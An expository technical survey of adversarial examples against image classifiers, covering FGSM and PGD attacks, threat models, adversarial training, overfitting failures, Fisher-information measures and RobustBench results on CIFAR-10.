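# Adversarial training and Fisher-information regularisation as defences against adversarial examples

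## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and Fisher information in outline

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a small change to a photograph's pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, makes an image classifier switch from the right label to a wrong one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which target a model after its training is over. The defences discussed here are applied during training. Adversarial training feeds the model altered inputs together with their correct labels. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective for some property of the model, for instance how fast its output changes as the input changes. One family of penalties measures that change with Fisher information,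 a statistical measure of how strongly a probability distribution responds to a small shift in whatever it depends on.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a hardly visible one for every image they tried in every network they studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times larger left about half of the digits correctly classified. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced this slow search with a one-step attack, which made it practical to train on many adversarial examples. For one type of network on MNIST, such training cut the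 error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### The classifier and its gradients

An image classifier is a function with adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values, and returns one score for each of $C$ classes. These scores are the logits, $z_1,\dots,z_C$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

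Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers.

Training needs a single number for how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. During training the images stay fixed, and the optimiser moves the weights against the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$. An attacker turns the arrangement around. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, lists for each of the 3,072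 values how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. For a softmax classifier it is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i (p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y])\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A small step along this gradient therefore tends to push down the logit of the correct class and to push up those of its rivals, the likeliest rivals most.

When $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, all the coefficients in the sum are close to zero, so the gradient provides little guidance to an attack even if an adversarial example lies nearby. This is an instance of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead an attack to them.

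### Threat models and budgets

Any classifier fails if the attacker is allowed to replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Testing a claim of robustness properly therefore requires a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an adversarial example untargeted if it only has to receive some wrong label, and targeted if it has to receive the label the attacker chose.

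An attacker's capabilities are usually specified by a limit $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, on the size of the change $\delta$. Size can be measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, which is the largest change to any single value, or by the $\ell_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which is ordinary Euclidean length. The customary budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for its public leaderboard of defences.

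Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. (Some papers keep the original scale and write $\epsilon = 8$ for the same budget.) The $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can change all 3,072 values by $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$ each (2.3 steps), or change a single value by half its range.

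Neither budget contains the other. A change that uses all 8 steps everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit, and the single large jump is far outside the $\ell_\infty$ limit. So a model that withstands every change within one budget may still fail on a change within the other.

To decide how large a perturbation to allow, Goodfellow and colleagues started from the precision of the data. A camera that stores 8 bits per value discards anything smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that. The customary $\ell_\infty$ budget is eight times larger and is justified differently. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds chosen so that the true label stays the same throughout the allowed set, though they grant that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark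 for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a sharper objection, reporting that the standard attack at 8/255 altered images so heavily that simple detectors caught nearly all of them. This matters for anyone who can put a detector in front of the model, but it is a weaker argument against the budget itself, because other attacks in the same experiments had similar success rates and were much harder to detect.

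The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge beyond the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its weights. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets.

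An attacker without access to the target can also build a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and submit them to the target. These are transferred attacks, and they work because different models share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of MNIST. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half, and enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, caused an error rate of 43% in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

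### FGSM and PGD

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes $\nabla_x L$ at the original image, keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies by the budget and adds the result to the image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

In practice, a final step clips any value outside the valid pixel range, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

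FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the loss is roughly linear close to $x$, with $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ equals $\epsilon$ with the sign of $g_i$, and the loss then rises by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. With $n$ input values and gradient entries of mean absolute value $m$, the rise is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs although no single value changes by more than $\epsilon$. This is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples exist. In a model that is close to linear and has thousands of input dimensions, many tiny changes add up to a large one. They supported this explanation by testing the linear attack on real networks. On CIFAR-10, with preprocessed pixels whose standard deviation was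 about 0.5, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ gave an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

FGSM is exact for a linear two-class model such as logistic regression. A deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the allowed set. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack in the following form.

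1. Start from the original image plus a random change inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original, and to the valid pixel range.
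5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

For an $\ell_2$ budget, each step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length $\epsilon$ whenever it is longer. PGD-20 means 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale, so four steps are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit, and the remaining steps can adjust the change.

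PGD can end on a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. This is good evidence for the networks they trained, but it does not exclude isolated higher peaks, as they acknowledged, and it does not apply to a model whose gradients are masked.

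### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every change in the allowed set. Nobody can compute that figure in general. Croce and colleagues point out that for norm budgets the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share still classified correctly after a named attack at a named budget. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more misclassifications. Certification methods prove lower bounds, which are often far below the true value.

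The gap between attacks can be wide. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon = 8$ and obtained these accuracies:

| Attack | Where the gradients came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD-7 | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |
| PGD-7 | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | The network itself | 50.0% |
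| PGD-20 | The network itself | 45.8% |

Testing with only the transferred attack in the second row would have shown almost no loss of accuracy, even though the network fails on more than half of the images under PGD-20. Robustness also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, where the wider of the two architectures in these experiments reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Researchers now commonly measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use gradients.

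### Adversarial training and regularisers as objectives

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the attack's output. If the worst-case loss at an image is small enough, no allowed change to that image can make the model misclassify it. But this guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which PGD approximates from below.

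A regulariser leaves the maximum out and adds a term to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda R(\theta,x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty $R$. $R$ may depend on the weights alone, on the gradient of the output with respect to the input, or on the difference between the predictions at $x$ and at some altered $x+\delta$. The last kind still requires a search for $\delta$, usually with PGD, so it is not sharply distinct from adversarial training.

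In one simple model the two approaches nearly coincide. For logistic regression with weights $w$ and offset $b$, Goodfellow and colleagues solved the inner maximisation exactly. For an input of the positive class, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - w^\top x - b)\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst case thus acts much like a penalty on the size of the weights. The difference is that the term sits inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an input with a comfortable margin. An ordinary weight penalty never lets up.

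### KL divergence and Fisher information

Penalties on predictions need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two predictions is zero only when they agree, and it is not symmetric. For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is about 0.37 and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is about 0.51, so it matters which prediction a method puts first.

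Fisher information describes the same kind of difference when the two distributions are very close. Let $p(y|z)$ be a distribution over labels that depends on some quantity $z$. The gradient $\nabla_z \log p(y|z)$ gives the direction in which to move $z$ to make label $y$ more probable, and its length gives how quickly the log-probability responds. The Fisher information matrix, in the definition that Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, take over from statistics, is the average of the product of this gradient with itself:

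$$G_z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|z)}\big[\nabla_z \log p(y|z)\;\nabla_z \log p(y|z)^\top\big]$$

The average is over labels drawn from the model's own prediction, so the correct label does not affect it. For a small shift $\eta$, the KL divergence between $p(y|z)$ and $p(y|z+\eta)$ is approximately $\tfrac12\eta^\top G_z\eta$. If there are two classes and $z$ is the difference between their logits, $G_z$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for a prediction of 99%, so a small shift in the logits barely changes a confident prediction.

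This definition does not specify what $z$ stands for, so three objects are named after Fisher, and they are easy to confuse.

If $z$ is the image $x$, with the weights held fixed, the result is the input Fisher information matrix $G_x$. For CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 rows and columns, and it differs from image to image. It measures how much a prediction changes when the input moves slightly in a given direction, and some defences penalise that change. Zhao and colleagues also used it to construct attacks, by moving the image in the direction that changes the prediction most.

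The Fisher–Rao distance compares two predictions, which may be far apart. It is the length of the shortest path from one distribution to the other when Fisher information measures each small step along the way. For class probabilities it has a closed form,

$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}\Big),$$

and unlike the KL divergence it is symmetric and cannot exceed $\pi$. The two distributions above are about 0.93 apart in either direction. Defences use it to penalise the gap between the prediction on a clean image and the prediction on its altered version.

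The Fisher–Rao norm concerns the weights, so $z$ is $\theta$, and the matrix $F_\theta$ is averaged over the data as well as over labels. The squared norm, $\theta^\top F_\theta\,\theta$, is a single number for the whole network and is used to measure or limit the network's complexity. Because the norm is an average and describes changes in the weights, a small value does not directly limit $G_x$ at any particular image.

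## How adversarial training works and how it overfits

Researchers either add regularisation penalties to adversarial training or compare them with it, so a penalty's value depends on how well adversarial training works alone. Since 2018, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has risen from about 44% to almost 74%, mostly because of better training data, larger networks and longer training.

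### The training loop

The min–max objective asks for the worst allowed change to every training image at the current weights. Mądry and colleagues approximate it one batch at a time:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, run $k$ steps of PGD while the weights stay fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with the original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
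4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

The altered images go stale as soon as the weights move, which is why the attack has to run again for every batch. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps for CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST with a budget of 0.3. They saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a batch, because the attack begins from a new random point whenever the same image comes round again. Clean images play no part in the loss. (Later variants such as TRADES and MART bring them back in.)

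The attack takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. For each batch, ordinary training uses one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Adversarial training uses one such pair for each PGD step and another for the weight update, so training with $k$ steps takes $k+1$ forward and $k+1$ backward passes. That is eight times as many passes as ordinary training for 7 steps and eleven times as many for 10 steps, a common choice now. The computation increases by slightly less than this because the attack's backward passes can skip the gradients for the weights.

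### Danskin's theorem

The optimiser in step 4 needs the gradient of the worst-case loss,

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The difficulty is that the worst $\delta$ depends on the weights, so a change in $\theta$ affects $\phi$ directly and also by moving the maximiser. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, removes this difficulty. If the loss is smooth enough in the weights, the allowed set is compact and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

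$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The optimiser can therefore treat the altered image as a fixed training image. Roughly speaking, $\delta^*$ already maximises the loss within the allowed set, so shifting it slightly cannot raise the loss to first order, and the indirect effect is zero.

This is easy to check for logistic regression. For an input of the positive class, the worst change is $\delta^* = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, so the exponent in the worst-case loss given earlier is $\epsilon\|w\|_1 - w^\top x - b$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) - x$. Differentiating $-w^\top(x+\delta^*) - b$ with $\delta^*$ held fixed gives the same result.

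Deep networks do not meet the conditions exactly, because units such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, have kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues argued that this can be ignored because training will practically never land on a kink. A harder problem is that when several changes to the input tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that it does, but their proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along that gradient. This does not imply that the loss falls when they move the other way, and Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

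For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the changes $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ tie for the highest loss. Let the gradient with respect to the weights be $(1,1)$ at $\delta_A$ and $(-2,1)$ at $\delta_B$. A tiny step of size $s$ along $-(1,1)$ lowers the loss at $\delta_A$ by $2s$ but raises it at $\delta_B$ by $s$, so the worst-case loss rises however small $s$ is. A step along $(0,-1)$ would have lowered both losses. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, looks for such a step. It collects several adversarial examples per image and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, finds the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example, two thirds of $(1,1)$ plus one third of $(-2,1)$ gives $(0,1)$, and the method steps in the opposite direction.

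*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that, for many images, the usual budgets are much larger than the distance to the nearest misclassified point, so if the attacker only wants an error, a whole region of changes ties for best. With cross-entropy, exact ties should be rare, but near-ties are common. Mądry and colleagues found local maxima of similar loss around an image that lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, at angles close to 90 degrees.

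So far the problem seems to do little harm in practice. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their directions raised robustness faster early in training and made training more stable. But plain PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard design, and they say current theory cannot explain why.

### When the attack misses the maximum

When PGD stops at a local maximum, the theorem no longer covers the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum within some smaller region around it, so a weight update still improves the model against an attacker confined to that region. This is a much weaker claim than the original. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on the empirical evidence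 that adversarial training produces robustness, at least against the kind of change used in training.

A one-weight model shows how badly an approximate attack can do. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* considers

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{-1\le x'\le 1}\;\max(\theta x',0)^2 .$$

At $\theta=1$ the worst input is $x'=1$, where the loss is $\theta^2$ and the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 2, so a descent step moves $\theta$ towards zero, as it should. But the slope in $x'$ is also zero at $x'=0$, so an attack that starts there does not move. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero there too, so training stops even though the model is as vulnerable as before.

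More generally, when an attack falls short of the maximum, training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The optimiser can reduce this bound by making the model robust or by changing the model so that the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist, and the objective does not favour the first solution over the second. The second is hard to reach when training uses a strong attack but easy when it uses a one-step attack, as the next subsection shows.

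Even if the attack found the exact maximum, there would be another gap, because the attack maximises cross-entropy while the defender cares about errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so it makes sense to minimise it over the weights, but maximising an upper bound need not maximise the error. Suppose there are three classes and the attack can choose between two changes to the input. One change leaves probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first, for a loss of 0.92. The other leaves 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.80. Only the second change causes an error, but an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first. Robey and colleagues instead have the attack maximise the margin by which a wrong class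 beats the correct one, while the weights are still trained to minimise cross-entropy. They report robustness similar to that of standard adversarial training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Replacing PGD with FGSM cuts the cost of adversarial training to two forward and two backward passes per batch. Mądry and colleagues tried this with their wider CIFAR-10 network and measured these accuracies at $\epsilon = 8$:

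| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified more images correctly under FGSM than without any attack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and the network had learned to infer the label from the resulting perturbation, an effect called label leaking. PGD found an adversarial example for every test image.

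Separately trained FGSM networks share this weakness. PGD examples made on a second FGSM-trained network of the same design fooled the first every time, while examples from a PGD-trained network left it 71.6% accurate. For smaller perturbation budgets, Mądry and colleagues found FGSM a reasonable training attack, because the loss is then often close to linear over the whole allowed set.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that one-step training can work at the customary budget, although researchers had for some time taken such results to mean that it does not. They started FGSM from a random point in the allowed set, took a step of 1.25 times the budget and clipped the result to that set. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way to about 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. They also described how one-step training fails, which they named catastrophic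 overfitting. For many epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD rises together with accuracy under FGSM. Then, often within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM jumps. As a remedy, they ran PGD on a small batch of training images from time to time and stopped training when accuracy on it collapsed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the random start only postpones the collapse, which still happens at larger budgets. They argue that the random start helps mainly by making the changes smaller. With the step size of Wong, Rice and Kolter, the average change has about 89% of the Euclidean length of a full FGSM change. The collapse doesn't require a deep network, since they also produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters. They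 attribute it to the model becoming strongly nonlinear inside the allowed set, so that FGSM's single step lands on harmless images.

Their repair is a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing the same way throughout the allowed set. It compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\Omega(\theta,x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

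Here $\eta$ is drawn uniformly from the $\ell_\infty$ budget and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero if they are parallel and 1 if they are at right angles. A loss that is linear in the input has the same gradient everywhere, so its penalty is zero, and FGSM is exact for such a loss. The penalty, called GradAlign, thus helps keep FGSM accurate during training, and the robustness comes from training on the FGSM examples. Minimising $\Omega$ requires differentiating a gradient, which adds backward passes.

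The GradAlign penalty let Andriushchenko and Flammarion train with FGSM at perturbation budgets where the random start alone failed. At 8/255 its advantage is slight. On the RobustBench leaderboard, their ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 43.93% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.21% for the ResNet-18 of Wong, Rice and Kolter, and its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.28% for a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. One-step training with GradAlign came within half a point of that robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 5 points lower (79.84% against 85.04%). This comparison is rough because the training recipes also differ in other ways.

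### Robust overfitting

A slower failure can occur even with a strong training attack, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, the size of the weight steps, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They named this pattern robust overfitting and observed it on several datasets and for both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets.

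Here the network withstands PGD on the images it trained on, but this robustness carries over less and less to new ones. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, where the attack itself breaks down. In ordinary training of large networks, by contrast, accuracy on clean test images usually holds steady or improves long after the network fits its training set perfectly.

Early stopping is the simple remedy. Researchers set some training images aside, attack them with PGD after each epoch, and keep the weights that did best on the attacked images. Choosing the weights on the test set instead would inflate the result. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported that early stopping alone matched nearly all the improvements others had claimed over PGD training by then. They also tried weight decay, data augmentation and other standard remedies for overfitting, and found none that on its own did significantly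 better than early stopping.

The RobustBench leaderboard supports them, with some reservations. Their early-stopped network has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Their network is twice as wide as the other two, so part of the gain over the 2018 result is due to size. Still, comparing the final weights of a plain PGD run with the best weights of a new method can show a gain of 8 points that comes only from the choice of checkpoint.

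Adversarial weight perturbation tries to remove the decline itself. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, had noticed that robustness carries over better to test images when the worst-case loss stays low for weights near the trained ones. They therefore attack the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

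The algorithm limits the length of the change $v$ in each layer to about half a per cent of the length of that layer's weights. For each batch, it first runs PGD on the images. It then moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes one more forward and backward pass than ordinary PGD training.

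Wu, Xia and Wang measured the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. With plain adversarial training, accuracy fell from 52.8% at the best checkpoint to 44.4% at the last. Weight perturbation raised the best accuracy to 55.4% and nearly eliminated the decline, with the last checkpoint at 54.7%. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 that combines weight perturbation with TRADES reaches 56.17%, about 3 points above TRADES alone on the same network.

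More recent work has reduced overfitting mainly by changing the training data. Wu, Song and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on a mixture of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones. They tested the last checkpoint rather than stopping early. One of their models reached a robust accuracy of 71.31% in a run of 2,000 epochs and 72.52% in a run of 6,000. That much extra training would have lowered robust accuracy on the curve reported by Rice, Wong and Kolter.

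The likely reason is that the network rarely sees the same generated image often enough to memorise it. If each epoch uses 50,000 images (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set) and four in five are generated, a run of 2,000 epochs uses each generated image less than twice on average. A run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone uses every image 200 times. Wu, Song and colleagues also trained models for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the model trained only on real images had a robust accuracy of 56.85%, and the model trained with 90% generated images had 73.77%.

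Other researchers still work on overfitting when only the original images are available. One proposed cause is hard labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 even for a heavily altered image. Gonçalves and colleagues cite a method that replaces them with softer labels taken from the model's own predictions. Softer labels matter less in the large-data setting, where Wu, Song and colleagues gained about half a point by moving a tenth of the label's probability to the other classes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, use inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the model more confident in the correct class. Earlier methods aligned predictions on adversarial examples with predictions on inverse ones. Luo and colleagues found that the extra confidence often came from the background of the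 picture, and they correct for this separately in each image. They report a smaller gap between robust accuracy in training and in testing.

### The gains from data, size and compute

Mądry and colleagues noticed that robustness needs large networks. On MNIST, their smallest networks learned to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under PGD-20 only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

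Generated data made scaling up more effective. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) produced up to 50 million additional training images with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. They reached 70.69% robust accuracy without an external dataset. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy depends on model size and on the amount and quality of the data. They used the resulting formulas to allocate computation more efficiently, and trained on 300 million generated images.

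On 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The numbers after "WideResNet" are the depth and the width factor, in that order.

| Training | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| PGD training with early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
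| TRADES with weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row had the highest robust accuracy on the list. Another entry adds a filtering module to the same network and scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to the module lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The best entry trained without generated or additional real images scored 58.09%. A small ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images does slightly better, at 58.50%.

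The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. An earlier entry used 100 million images from an older diffusion model and reached 66.10% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-70-16. Wang and colleagues used half as many images from a better generator and gained more than 4 points with the same type of network. Accuracy on clean images rises along with robust accuracy in these entries.

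Wu, Song and colleagues report a still higher figure, 74.97%, for a large vision transformer. They measured this themselves with AutoAttack, and the model was not on the April 2026 list. Their experiments partly separate the effects of model size and training time. The smaller model started at 71.31%. Moving to the larger model added 0.9 points, and training the smaller one three times as long added 1.2. They got the best result by training the larger model for 10,000 epochs. At the speed they report, and again counting 50,000 images per epoch, that run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

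For the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the best RobustBench model at the time of the 2025 paper was a WideResNet-70-16, with 84.97% robust accuracy and 95.54% clean accuracy. The paper's transformer reached 86.06% and 97.00%.

Further scaling may not close the remaining gap to perfect accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture showed. If that estimate holds, the realistic target for this budget is about 90% rather than 100%, and the best models are some 16 points below it.

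A fair test of a new penalty should compare it with adversarial training on the same network, with the same data, training length and stopping rule, and should use a strong attack. Gonçalves and colleagues gave a PGD-trained ResNet-18 an added module that rescales the network's internal signals. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points under PGD-20 but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Two older modules in the same comparison raised accuracy under PGD-20 but lowered it under AutoAttack.

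Gains measured on the original 50,000 training images can also shrink once there is more data. On RobustBench, weight perturbation adds about 3 points to TRADES without extra data. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained with additional real images, the entry with weight perturbation scores 60.04%, only half a point above the 59.53% of the earlier entry without it. With 20 million generated images, a revised KL penalty scores 67.73%, compared with the 67.31% that Wang and colleagues reached on the same network.

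## Penalties on the distance between clean and perturbed predictions

The loss in PGD training depends only on altered images and their labels, so it has no setting for trading clean accuracy for robustness. TRADES, MART and FIRE provide one by adding to the loss the gap between the model's predictions on a clean image and on an altered version of it. They differ in how they measure the gap and in which images they weight most heavily.

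### Natural error and boundary error

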